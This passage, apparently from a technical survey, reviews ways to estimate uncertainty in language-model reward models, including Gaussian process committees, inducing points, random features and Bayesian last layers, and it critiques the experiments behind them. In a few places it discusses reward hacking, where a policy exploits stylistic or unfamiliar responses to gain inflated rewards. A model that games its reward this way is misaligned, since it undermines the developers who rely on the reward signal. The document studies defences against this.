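The weighted product looks better when the parts are random. Deisenroth and Ng predicted US flight delays from up to 5 million past flights, with 150 to 250 flights per expert. The average negative log probability per prediction, where lower is better, was 8.1 to 8.7 for the weighted product, 8.4 to 9.1 for the robust committee machine, 14.7 to 19.5 for the original committee machine, and 14.1 to 26.3 for the plain product. But the robust committee machine had slightly smaller errors than the weighted product.

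### Random or clustered parts

Liu and colleagues also ran the same committees on random and clustered parts of two robotics datasets, with 10,000 and 44,484 training points. Clustered parts generally gave better results. A random part covers the whole input space thinly and captures only the broad shape of the function, while a clustered part can capture its detail in one region. The weighted product was an exception and did well with random parts on the larger dataset, in line with the theory.

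For preference data, clustering would group comparisons by topic, for example by the embeddings of their prompts. One expert would then receive all fifty tax-law comparisons from the earlier example. The robust weights would let its predictions dominate on tax questions, where the other experts would stay close to the prior. In a plain average, the four experts trained without tax-law comparisons would outweigh it.

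Developers can't always choose how the data is split. Data divided by company or month is neither randomly split nor cleanly clustered, and each part may have its own annotators. All the rules above assume that every part reflects the same reward function. If two companies' annotators have different preferences, the committee will treat their disagreement as noise and predict a compromise with a small variance.

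On the same robotics data, every committee became less accurate as the data was split among more experts, from 8 up to 64 on the smaller dataset and from 36 up to 288 on the larger.

Other methods model the dependence between experts directly. Rullière and colleagues' nested aggregation treats the experts' predictions as correlated random variables and computes the best linear combination of them. The method is consistent, but it requires the covariance between every pair of experts for each new input. With 16 experts on the smaller robotics dataset, it took 2,852 seconds, compared with 78 for the generalised robust committee, and was no more accurate. *Gaussian Experts Selection Using Graphical Models* (Jalali, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2021) reduces the computation by keeping only the experts whose predictions are most strongly connected to those of the others.

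A later method, from *Gaussian Graphical Models as an Ensemble Method for Distributed Gaussian Processes* (Jalali and Kasneci, 2022), estimates the dependence between experts from their predictions. In a test with 10,000 artificial data points and up to 40 experts, it was slightly more accurate than nested aggregation and took a fraction of the time. However, Jalali and Kasneci evaluated only its mean predictions and left a full predictive distribution to future work, so the method can't supply the error bar that a cautious reward model needs.

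### Adapting the committee to comparisons

All these experiments predict measured numbers, whereas a comparison gives only a binary label for the difference between two rewards. The kernel is easy to adapt. If k is the prior covariance between the rewards of two responses, and comparison i is between responses aᵢ and bᵢ, then the covariance between the reward differences in comparisons i and j is

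k(aᵢ, aⱼ) − k(aᵢ, bⱼ) − k(bᵢ, aⱼ) + k(bᵢ, bⱼ).

Each expert can now work with reward differences as its unknown values.

The label is harder to handle because its likelihood is logistic, not Gaussian. *The Generalized Bayesian Committee Machine* (Tresp, 2000) gives a solution for binary labels in general. Each expert finds the most probable values given its own part of the data, then fits a Gaussian there with the same curvature (a Laplace approximation). In effect, each label becomes a measurement with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. This variance is 4 for an even comparison and 21 for one with p = 0.95, so lopsided comparisons carry little information. Because p depends on the fit, the expert must repeat the calculation, typically about ten times. The committee formulas then apply unchanged.

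Tresp tested this on small classification problems. On a diabetes dataset with 600 training examples, a single Gaussian process trained on all of them classified 77.5% of cases correctly, and committees whose experts were each trained on 10 or 100 examples scored between 76.6% and 78.2%. On artificial data with non-overlapping classes, the accuracy of a one-pass version rose from under 95% with 1,000 examples to over 98.5% with 60,000. These results don't show whether the variances were right.

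The variances may be unreliable when parts are small, because each expert builds its approximation around its own estimate. Suppose the difference in reward has a prior variance of 1, and the same response wins all ten of its comparisons, one in each part. Each expert sees one win and estimates a difference of 0.40, where p is close to 0.6 and a label appears informative. The committee machine combines these results into an estimate of 1.46 with a variance of 0.29. A single Laplace approximation to all ten labels gives 1.63 with a variance of 0.42, because p is 0.84 at that point and each label is less informative. By this standard, the committee's variance is about 30% too small, even though the labels are independent. Larger parts would reduce the discrepancy.

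Combining predictions for each response separately causes a further error. Suppose two responses have independent rewards, each with prior variance 1, so their difference has variance 2. The comparisons in each of ten parts, taken alone, reduce the variance of the difference to 1 and give no information about the sum. The committee machine applied to the difference gives 1/v = 10 × 1 − 9 × ½ = 5.5, a variance of 0.18.

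Combining the experts' variances separately for each response makes each reward look too certain and the choice between the two responses too uncertain. Each expert's variance for a single response is 0.75, and combining these gives 0.23 per response. The correct figure is 0.55, because the sum of the two rewards is as uncertain as before. Adding the two combined variances gives 0.46 for the variance of the difference, which is 2.5 times too large.

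Tresp's original formula avoids this because it combines whole covariance matrices. If Sᵢ is expert i's covariance matrix for all the responses being scored, mᵢ its vector of means and S₀ the prior covariance matrix, then

S⁻¹ = Σᵢ Sᵢ⁻¹ − (K − 1)S₀⁻¹ and m = S · Σᵢ Sᵢ⁻¹mᵢ.

For two responses, these are 2 × 2 matrices. For best-of-n, the system could score all n candidates together, but the computation grows with the cube of n. It could instead combine the reward differences pair by pair, but the experts' weights would vary between pairs, and the combined differences might not produce a consistent ranking.

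Tresp also found that the committee is more accurate when it predicts several points together, and most accurate when there are at least as many points as the estimator has degrees of freedom. In the extrapolation example, it helps to also predict the reward of the similar response that all ten parts determine, because the parts have no other information in common and the independence assumption then holds. Candidates for one prompt may be too alike to have this effect, so a reward model would probably need to add a fixed set of varied reference responses to each calculation.

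### A committee that talks to people

The application closest to language is a spoken dialogue system. Gašić, Mrkšić and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning*, trained a system to help users find restaurants, hotels or laptops. At each turn it chose an action, such as asking about the price range. One Gaussian process per subject estimated the total future reward of each action, and a Bayesian committee machine combined the estimates. To compare situations across subjects, the kernel matched each subject's most informative attributes, so that a laptop's battery rating could correspond to a hotel's price range.

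With 250 simulated dialogues per subject, a laptop expert alone succeeded in 67.6% of dialogues and a single Gaussian process trained on all three subjects in 70.9%. The committee reached 77.1%, about the same as training on 750 laptop dialogues (77.3%). With 2,500 dialogues per subject, the committee's advantage over the laptop expert shrank from 9.5 to 2.6 percentage points. In a test with people recruited online, a committee trained from scratch earned consistently higher rewards on laptops than a single expert.

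These results show that precision-based weights can transfer what one expert has learned to a subject where another has little data. But the task was much easier than scoring free text, because the system chose from a short list of actions and received a numerical reward of 20 points for success minus one per turn. The system also drew random values from the predicted distributions so that it would try uncertain actions, which is the opposite of how a cautious reward model uses uncertainty. Gašić and colleagues measured rewards, success rates and dialogue lengths, but did not test calibration.

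The evidence for using a committee as a language model's reward model is indirect. None of the experiments described here combined Gaussian processes trained on human comparisons of text, or optimised a language model against such a committee. The regression tests used at most 90 input features, while a language model's embedding has thousands. A committee can also detect an unfamiliar response only if the response's embedding lies far from those in the training data.

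## Gaussian process approximations trained in small batches

Summarising a single Gaussian process by its values at a few hundred chosen inputs, called inducing points, reduces computation without splitting the data. In the regression tests by Liu, Cai and colleagues, a method of this kind did about as well as the best committee. It can also train on small random batches of comparisons, as ordinary reward models do.

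### A likelihood for comparisons

The usual starting point is *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005). Each item x has an unobserved value f(x), which here is the reward, and f has a Gaussian process prior. The annotator perceives each value with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² and prefers the item that seems better. The difference between the two noise terms has variance 2σ², so

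P(a preferred to b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / √(2σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead, the same argument gives the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model, as Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*.

The two curves are almost the same after rescaling, but Φ is easier to average over a Gaussian posterior. If the two rewards have posterior means μ_a and μ_b and covariance matrix V, the predicted probability is

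Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(2σ² + V_aa + V_bb − 2V_ab)).

The last three terms under the square root are the variance of the difference in reward, so greater uncertainty moves the predicted probability towards 0.5. With 2σ² = 1 and a mean difference of 1, the probability is 0.84 if the difference is known exactly and 0.69 if its variance is 3.

The computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, not the number of comparisons. This saves a lot of computation when the same items recur in many comparisons. But in most language-model preference data, nearly every response appears only once, so 62,000 comparisons involve about 124,000 items.

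### Inducing points and the lower bound

Let u be the vector of rewards at m inducing points, with prior covariance matrix S₀. The method approximates the posterior of u by a Gaussian q(u) with adjustable mean and covariance S, and predicts every other reward from u. To fit q, it maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the n observed labels:

L = Σᵢ E_q[log P(labelᵢ | f)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)).

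The first term rewards agreement with the comparisons, and the second penalizes distance from the prior p(u). The gap between L and the log probability of the labels is the divergence of the approximation from the true posterior, so raising L improves the approximation.

The comparisons affect training only through a sum over all n of them. The method can estimate this sum from a random batch of B comparisons by multiplying the batch's sum by n/B. With 62,000 comparisons and batches of 200, each sampled comparison counts 310 times. Without this factor, the method would behave as if it had only 200 labels, and its error bars would be far too wide.

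Simpson and Gurevych (2018) developed this approach for preferences in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*. They replace the likelihood with a Gaussian approximation around the current estimate, then update the posterior precision as a running average:

new S⁻¹ = (1 − γ) · old S⁻¹ + γ · (S₀⁻¹ + (n/B) · precision contributed by the batch).

The step size γ shrinks as training proceeds, which averages out the randomness of individual batches. Each step takes on the order of Bm² + B²m + m³ operations, regardless of the dataset's size. With 500 inducing points and batches of 200, that is about 200 million operations. One pass over 62,000 comparisons takes about 60 billion operations, compared with 240 trillion to factorise the full matrix for those comparisons once. These counts exclude computing the kernel, which takes more operations as the number of input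 features grows.

Several machines can process batches in parallel and send their results to a central machine, which averages them. The data can therefore stay in parts, but the machines must exchange m × m matrices throughout training, whereas a committee's experts work separately until the end. A stream is harder because calculating the factor n/B requires knowing the total number of comparisons, and each batch should be a random sample of all of them.

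### Ranking arguments

Simpson and Gurevych tested the method on 1,052 arguments from online debates, covering both sides of 16 topics. The labels came from crowd workers, who judged which of two arguments was more convincing. The model trained on 31 of the 32 sides and predicted comparisons on the remaining one. Its 32,310 input features included word counts, grammatical patterns and the average of 300-dimensional word embeddings.

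The "clean" training data had 11,642 comparisons left after conflicting and low-confidence labels were removed. The noisy data had 16,927 comparisons with one original label each. The baselines were a support vector machine, a small recurrent neural network, and a Gaussian process that takes both arguments as one input and classifies the pair without assigning rewards. For comparison with the log losses in the table, a model that always predicts 0.5 would score 0.69.

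| Method | Accuracy, clean | Log loss, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Log loss, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 79% | 0.47 | 70% | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network | 77% | 0.57 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Gaussian process on rewards | 79% | 0.47 | 77% | 0.50 |
| Gaussian process on pairs | 81% | 0.43 | 73% | 0.53 |

Modelling rewards helped most when labels conflicted. The pair classifier was best on clean data but lost eight percentage points on noisy data, while the reward model lost two. A single reward function makes all predictions follow one consistent ranking, so other comparisons involving the same arguments can counteract a wrong label.

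Log loss reflects both accuracy and calibration, and neither this study nor its successor reports a calibration error. Some results show that a Gaussian process does not guarantee good probabilities. With word embeddings as its only input, the reward model was 71% accurate but had a log loss of 1.12, much worse than guessing 0.5 every time, so many of its errors must have been confident. Fitting the kernel's length-scales, which set how quickly correlation falls with distance in each feature, raised accuracy from 79% to 80% but worsened the log loss from 0.47 to 0.51. It also increased the running time on a desktop computer from about 10 minutes to 2 hours for each of the 32 test sets.

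The paper also reports an average entropy of 2.443 for wrong predictions and 0.129 for correct ones, as evidence that the model was more uncertain when it was wrong. But a choice between two options has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so these figures must be mislabelled. In an active learning test, the Gaussian process reached 70% accuracy with 100 labels, while the two non-Bayesian baselines did not reach that with 400. All three models were given labels for the comparisons they were least certain about. The result therefore shows that the Gaussian process learns well from few labels, but not that selecting comparisons by its uncertainty works better than selecting them at random.

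### Separating taste from noise

The Gaussian process above treats all disagreement between annotators as noise. In *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019), the reward of item x for person j is

f(x, j) = t(x) + Σ_c v_c(x) · w_c(j).

Here t is a consensus shared by everyone, each v_c is a pattern of taste, and w_c(j) is how strongly person j shares it. All these functions have Gaussian process priors, and the method trains them in batches as before.

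The crowd model did much better than a single reward function on the sushi data. Given 20 comparisons from each of 100 people, it predicted 84% of their other choices, with a log loss of 0.33, compared with 65% and 0.62 for the single function. Much of what would look like aleatoric uncertainty under a single function was stable personal taste, which more labels from the same people can reveal. On the noisy argument data, with 1,442 annotators, accuracy rose only from 77% to 79% for the consensus and from 71% to 72% for individuals. Log loss got slightly worse, rising from 0.51 to 0.52 for the consensus and from 0.56 to 0.58 for individuals.

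The extra structure makes the crowd model slower. With 50,000 comparisons from 5,000 people, it took 30 minutes on a 12-core server, compared with one minute for the single function. For both models, however, running time on the argument data increased only slightly with more items or comparisons.

### How too few inducing points distort the variance

In both studies, accuracy rose quickly with the number of inducing points and then levelled off. Removing the inducing-point approximation from the crowd model made no difference on the 100-person sushi data, but that dataset has only ten items. Neither result shows whether the variances were right, and the formula for them suggests that they could become wrong before accuracy drops.

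Let c be the vector of prior covariances between a response's reward and the rewards at the inducing points, and v₀ the response's prior variance. Its posterior variance is

(v₀ − cᵀS₀⁻¹c) + cᵀS₀⁻¹ S S₀⁻¹c.

The first part is the variance that the inducing points cannot explain. It doesn't depend on the labels, so more data doesn't reduce it.

As an example, suppose there is one inducing point and all prior variances are 1. The only labelled response has a correlation of 0.71 with the inducing point, and the data determine that this response's reward is exactly 2. The results follow from the formulas above as the amount of data goes to infinity.

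| | Correct mean | Approximate mean | Correct variance | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled response | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inducing point | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The approximation wrongly gives the labelled response a higher variance than the unlabelled one. It treats every label as evidence about the inducing point and ignores that the labelled response's reward can vary independently of that point. A cautious policy would therefore avoid the response that annotators know well and move towards an unlabelled one with an inflated score. The committee machine also inflates scores when it extrapolates, but it does so because the parts share information, whereas here the cause is too few inducing points.

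Simpson and Gurevych reduce this risk by placing the inducing points at the centres of clusters of training items. A centre usually has real items close to it in two or three dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions the items in a roughly spherical cluster are all about the same distance d from each other and about 0.71d from the centre. With a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale d, each item has a correlation of 0.78 with the centre, so a single inducing point there leaves 39% of every item's prior variance unexplained. The choice of centres also affects predictions. When the clustering was repeated with 20 random seeds, accuracy on one test set had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

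High dimensions also make the kernel hard to set. In the argument models, the kernel is a product of one factor per feature. If two arguments differ by the median amount in every feature, and each length-scale equals that amount, each factor is 0.48 and the product of all 32,310 is effectively zero. Every argument would then look unrelated to every other. In 2019, Simpson and Gurevych multiplied the length-scales by 20√32,310, or about 3,600, which raises the correlation between the same two arguments to 0.996. The smallest of the four multipliers they tried would give 0.22. They chose among the four by accuracy on the training data, which does not show which one gives the right error bars.

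A language model's embedding usually has several thousand dimensions, and inputs in some applications have many more. *GPEC* (2026), a method for captioning heart-scan videos, takes inputs with 294,912 dimensions but uses 11 inducing points, so labels can reduce uncertainty about at most 11 independent combinations of function values.

### Random features

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a prompt and two responses together and predict the difference in reward. They replace the linear output layer with a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, which approximates a Gaussian process with random features instead of inducing points.

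Let h be the model's embedding of the pair. The layer computes 4,096 features,

φⱼ(h) = √(2/4,096) · cos(wⱼ · h + bⱼ),

where the entries of wⱼ are fixed random draws from a standard Gaussian and bⱼ is a random angle. The product of two such cosines is

2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b).

Averaging over b removes the last term, and averaging over w turns the other into exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). The inner product φ(h)·φ(h′) therefore approximates a squared-exponential kernel, with a typical error of about 1/64 for 4,096 features. A Gaussian process with this kernel becomes a linear model with 4,096 weights, whose posterior precision is approximately

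τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ.

Here τ is the prior precision of each weight and pᵢ is the predicted probability for comparison i. Each comparison adds one term to the sum, so the system can process batches in any order or combine sums from several machines. The matrix takes 134 megabytes at 8 bytes per entry, whether there are seven thousand comparisons or 26 million. But the features must not change while the sum accumulates, so Xu and colleagues train all the model's weights for two passes over the data, freeze them, and compute the matrix in a third pass.

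The model divides its predicted difference for a new pair by an uncertainty score u = √(1 + λv), where v = φᵀΣφ is the posterior variance and Σ is the inverse of that matrix. With λ = π/8, or 0.39, this would approximate the average of the logistic function over the posterior. Xu and colleagues use λ = 10, which shrinks the predictions much more, and they do not report calibration error.

Their settings also show that u is better read as a ranking than as an error bar. With τ = 0.001, the variance before training is about 1,000, which makes u about 100. On RewardBench, only 1.9% of pairs had a u above 1.45, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11. Training had thus removed more than 99.9% of the prior variance for nearly every pair, even though this benchmark differs from the training data. This is probably because the 6,766 training comparisons, each entered in both orders, cover almost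 every direction in a space of 4,096 features. An exact Gaussian process with this kernel would return to the prior far from the data, but an approximation with a fixed number of features does so less and less as the dataset grows.

The uncertainty also depends on whether unfamiliar text has an unfamiliar embedding. Spectral normalisation is meant to ensure this by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps preserve distances. The original method applies it throughout the network, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), but Xu and colleagues apply it only in the last transformer block. The survey also notes that the method misses differences between separately trained networks because it computes the variance for one fixed embedding.

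Xu and colleagues chose to model pairs of responses because comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. But this constant cancels in the variance of the difference between two rewards, so a Gaussian process on single rewards would have worked too. It would also guarantee a consistent ranking, and would need only four passes through the language model for four responses. The pair model needs twelve because it processes each of the six pairs in both orders.

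### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Most methods so far lower the reward of uncertain responses. When the uncertainty u exceeds a threshold, Xu and colleagues instead send the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that is slower but more accurate, and use its judgment. A good but unfamiliar response can then keep a high score.

They compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs where the combined system preferred the correct response.

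| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the improvement from sending all of them. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but routing by uncertainty still beat random routing at equal running time. With about 540 seconds for the whole benchmark, routing by uncertainty reached 90.6% and random routing 89.1%.

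Random routing is a weak baseline, though. A simpler rule would send the judge the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the Gaussian process layer contributes. Some of the gain may also come from recognising topics. On RM-Bench, routing by uncertainty helped most in mathematics and coding, where the reward model was weakest and the judge was much stronger.

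In RM-Bench's hard subset, the worse response has the more appealing style. The reward model was right on only 44.9% of these pairs, and its errors there are close to the kind that reward hacking exploits. Sending the most uncertain 10.7% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the hard subset to 49.2%, compared with 48.0% when the pairs were chosen at random. Sending 44.1% raised it to 65.3%, still well below the judge's own accuracy of 78.9%. The reward model evidently assigned low uncertainty to many of the pairs it got wrong because of style.

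Xu and colleagues then used the system to train a language model, also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 19,456 UltraFeedback prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the training signal for each response was its average predicted lead over the other three. The judge's verdicts counted as a lead of 2, 0 or −2. The table compares the resulting models on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 judges responses against those of an older GPT-4, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length.

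| Training | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| Reward model only | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| 18.3% to the judge, by uncertainty | 29.8 | 26.5 |
| 17.5% to the judge, at random | 28.5 | 26.0 |

The Arena-Hard results have margins of about two percentage points, so the difference between the two kinds of routing could be due to chance. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge gave a lower win rate than using no judge, 26.5%, which suggests the results are noisy. The experiment also has no gold reward model and covers only one pass over the prompts, so it does not show whether routing would prevent reward hacking under longer optimisation.

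The same signal could be used to choose which questions to ask people. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the uncertainty of a reward head with about 512 weights to choose which comparisons humans should label. That head is linear in the embedding and needs no random features. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also uses a linear model, which it calls a "Gaussian process parametrization", but fits it to numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

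## A Bayesian last layer, computed part by part

A linear reward head on a frozen backbone has only a few thousand weights, so a developer can compute an approximate posterior over all of them, including their correlations, without random features or inducing points. Several machines can split this calculation without changing its result.

### The Laplace approximation

Let z be the backbone's embedding of a prompt and response, and let the reward be θᵀz. Each weight in θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and precision λ. The Laplace approximation to the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights, which minimise the log loss summed over all comparisons plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of this objective at those weights. If the loss rises steeply when θ moves in some direction, few other values in that direction are plausible, so the variance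 there is small.

For one comparison, let p be the probability that the head gives to the observed label. The curvature of −log p is p(1 − p) times the outer product of the feature difference z⁺ − z⁻ with itself. Summing over all comparisons and adding the prior gives

H = Σ w(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI, with w = p(1 − p).

The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the best weights with covariance H⁻¹. For two new responses with embeddings z and z′, the variance of the difference in reward is

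(z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′).

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) construct an example in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that shows what this variance can detect. The embeddings are two-dimensional, and the better response's embedding minus the worse one's is (1, 0) on every prompt except one, where it is (−½, √3/2). A small random sample of prompts will almost certainly miss the exception.

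Suppose the sample has 100 comparisons, the better response wins all of them, and λ is 0.1. On the common prompts, the head scores the better response 5.2 points higher, with a standard deviation of 1.3. On the rare prompt, it wrongly scores the better response 2.6 points lower, but with a standard deviation of 2.8. No comparison covered the second dimension, so the variance there still equals the prior variance.

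This error bar depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation on the rare prompt is 8.8. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) chooses λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation gives a formula for the marginal likelihood, so choosing λ this way needs no held-out data.

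*RewardUQ* instead tries three values of λ on validation data. As written, its formulas also imply two different priors, because it fits the head by minimizing the average loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² but builds H from the sum over comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the fit implies a prior precision of 620, but H uses only 0.01. So in a direction that no comparison covers, the reported standard deviation is about 250 times what the prior in the fit implies.

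A separate error bar for each response also includes uncertainty about the prompt, which can hide the differences between responses. H contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, so features that describe the prompt alone keep their prior variance. Suppose these features add 100 to the variance of every response, while the responses' own features add 0.01 for one response and 1 for another. The standard deviations are then 10.00 and 10.05, so subtracting one standard deviation from each score lowers both by almost the same amount. Without the prompt's contribution, the standard deviations would be 0.1 and 1. Subtracting the average embedding of several responses to the same prompt from each response's embedding removes most of that contribution.

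### Adding up the parts

As with Xu and colleagues' random features, the sum has one term per comparison, so K machines can divide it between them:

H = λI + H₁ + … + H_K,

where H_k contains the terms for part k. Each machine sends its matrix to a coordinator, which adds them together and adds λI once. There are no surplus copies of the prior to remove, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed all the data.

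This works only if every machine uses the same frozen backbone, because each entry of H refers to a particular pair of features. The machines must also use the same θ, because the weights w depend on it. Estimating θ separately on each machine brings back the error that made the Gaussian process committee's variance about 30% too small in the example of ten parts with one win each. With a shared estimate, the ten matrices add up to exactly the pooled result.

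The machines can compute this estimate together using Newton's method. The coordinator sends out the current θ, each machine returns the gradient of its loss along with H_k, and the coordinator solves for a better θ. The loss is convex, so a few rounds are usually enough. A system that can read each comparison only once has to approximate the estimate.

At 4,096 dimensions, H has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 megabytes in 32-bit precision, however many comparisons there are. Running the backbone takes most of the compute, but each response has to go through it only once. Das and colleagues point out that one can store the feature differences and reuse them.

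| Comparisons | Storage for feature differences | Size of H | Upper limit on the typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 1 gigabyte | 67 megabytes | 0.66 |
| 273,000 | 4.5 gigabytes | 67 megabytes | 0.32 |
| 26 million | 426 gigabytes | 67 megabytes | 0.03 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the root-mean-square standard deviation of the reward differences in the training comparisons, assuming an average weight w of 0.15. The limit holds because the variances of these differences, each multiplied by its weight, add up to at most 4,096, the number of dimensions.

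### Leaving out the weights

Whenever θ changes, so do all the weights w, and computing H exactly requires another pass over every comparison. In the practical version of their algorithm, Das and colleagues avoid this by dropping the weights:

V = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

A new comparison then adds one term to V and leaves the others alone.

Using V instead of H makes the error bars too narrow. The weight w is at most 1/4, reached at p = 0.5. If we ignore λ, the variance computed from H is therefore at least four times the variance computed from V, so V understates the standard deviation by at least a factor of two.

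Doubling the result doesn't correct this, because the factor is 2.5 if the comparisons have p = 0.8 and 4.6 if they have p = 0.95. In the two-dimensional example, V gives a standard deviation of 0.1 on the common prompts instead of 1.3. Annotators always agreed on those prompts, which determines the direction of the preference but not the size of the reward difference. A policy that pushes the same feature far beyond its usual range increases the error from that feature's weight along with the reward.

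Das and colleagues write κ for the largest possible value of 1/w. The standard deviation from V is too small by a factor of at most √κ, which is about 12 if rewards can differ by up to 5 points (κ = 150).

*RewardUQ* also uses V, and forms its bounds by multiplying the standard deviation by 0.5. In directions that the data cover well, the bounds therefore extend at most a quarter of a Laplace standard deviation to either side of the estimate.

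The shortcut may save little time in practice. With 4,000 labelled comparisons and Gemma-2B's 2,048 features, recomputing H takes about 17 billion multiplications. Scoring 8,000 candidate pairs for labelling, which the algorithm does before every batch, takes about twice as many.

### Choosing comparisons to label

A constant error in the standard deviation does not matter when the task is only to rank comparisons by uncertainty. In each batch, Das and colleagues request labels for the pairs whose reward differences have the largest standard deviation according to V. V does not depend on the labels, so with a frozen backbone, a developer could choose the whole sequence of pairs before anyone labels the first one. The first batch consists of the pairs whose embeddings differ most.

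The first experiment used GPT-2 on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of annotators. A reward model trained on a selected 5% of the comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The second experiment used Gemma-2B on single-turn dialogue, with 2,000 comparisons for each method. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses of the policy trained with selected comparisons higher 60% of the time.

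These results look much better than those of Gleave and Irving, who found that selecting pairs with ensembles gave no significant gain over random selection. But Das and colleagues assembled the dialogue data to show the value of selection, and more than half the pairs had nearly equal rewards. They also compared their method only with random selection, so it is unclear whether using V works better than always choosing the pairs whose embeddings differ most.

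*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (November 2025) keeps the weights and, after ordinary training, computes the exact H for a head with about 512 parameters. The fixed size of H helped in a test where the system had to find the minimum of a ten-dimensional function from comparisons alone. A Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the Bayesian last layer completed all 4,000.

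In the language-model experiment, the policy generated several responses to each prompt. The system sampled a reward for each response from the posterior and selected the response with the highest sampled reward. It then chose a second response for comparison by one of several rules, and another reward model, PairRM, labeled the pair. The table shows how often the resulting reward model agreed with PairRM on test comparisons.

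| How the system chose the rival | 1,400 comparisons, three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain outcome | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strong candidate | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Baseline with two random responses | 56.1% | 54.9% |

With 3,500 comparisons, the rule that relied most on the variance gave the smallest gain, so much of the benefit may come from comparing strong responses with each other. The second column is noisy because it comes from a single run with 1,000 test comparisons, and the baseline's accuracy was lower with more data.

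The experiment also departs from the method's assumption of a frozen backbone by training the last two layers of the network, about 6 million weights. The posterior covers fewer than one in ten thousand of these weights. Because the features changed with every update, the system could not reuse earlier terms of H. The paper did not test calibration or train a policy on penalised rewards.

### Unfamiliar text with familiar features

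A Bayesian last layer can detect unfamiliar text only if the backbone gives that text unfamiliar features. This is the main objection to the method, and it also applies to the other methods built on embeddings.

Suppose the backbone in the two-dimensional example fails to represent the second feature, so that the responses to the rare prompt differ only by −½ along the first. The head still scores the better response 2.6 points lower, but the standard deviation falls from 2.8 to 0.6, so it no longer warns that the ranking may be wrong. In the extreme case, an answer with a genuine legal citation and one with an invented citation have the same embedding. The head then gives them equal rewards, and the variance of the difference is exactly zero.

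More comparisons do not solve this. The posterior is computed as if some linear function of the embedding were the true reward, so its variance keeps shrinking as data accumulate. With 26 million comparisons, the typical standard deviation on the training pairs is at most about 0.03. Most of the remaining error comes from the features, and H does not measure that error.

In *RewardUQ*, frozen-backbone methods ranked below methods that fine-tune the language model when the backbone was a general-purpose Qwen 3 model. Frozen-backbone methods did considerably better with Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which had already been trained on 26 million comparisons, and the Bayesian head scored highest in most settings. These results favour starting from an existing reward model. However, that earlier training could have produced different features, and the posterior over the head does not include this uncertainty.

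### Uncertainty in the adapters

Adapters change the features, so a posterior over their weights covers some of the missing uncertainty. Let g and g′ be the gradients of two responses' scores with respect to the adapter and head weights, and let Σ be the posterior covariance of those weights. To first order, the variance of the difference in reward is

(g − g′)ᵀΣ(g − g′).

Two responses with the same final embedding usually have different activations in earlier layers, so their gradients differ and the variance can be nonzero. But the pretrained weights stay fixed, and the approximation covers only small changes around one trained adapter, so it can still miss a feature that such changes would not produce.

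The full curvature matrix H is also too large to store. The adapters that Yang and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B in 2023 have about 6 million weights, so H would take up 144 terabytes. Yang and colleagues instead approximate each layer's part of the matrix by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. One of these can still have 4,096 rows and columns, so they store a low-rank version and update it incrementally. Separate machines could combine such approximations, but the result would no longer match the pooled calculation exactly.

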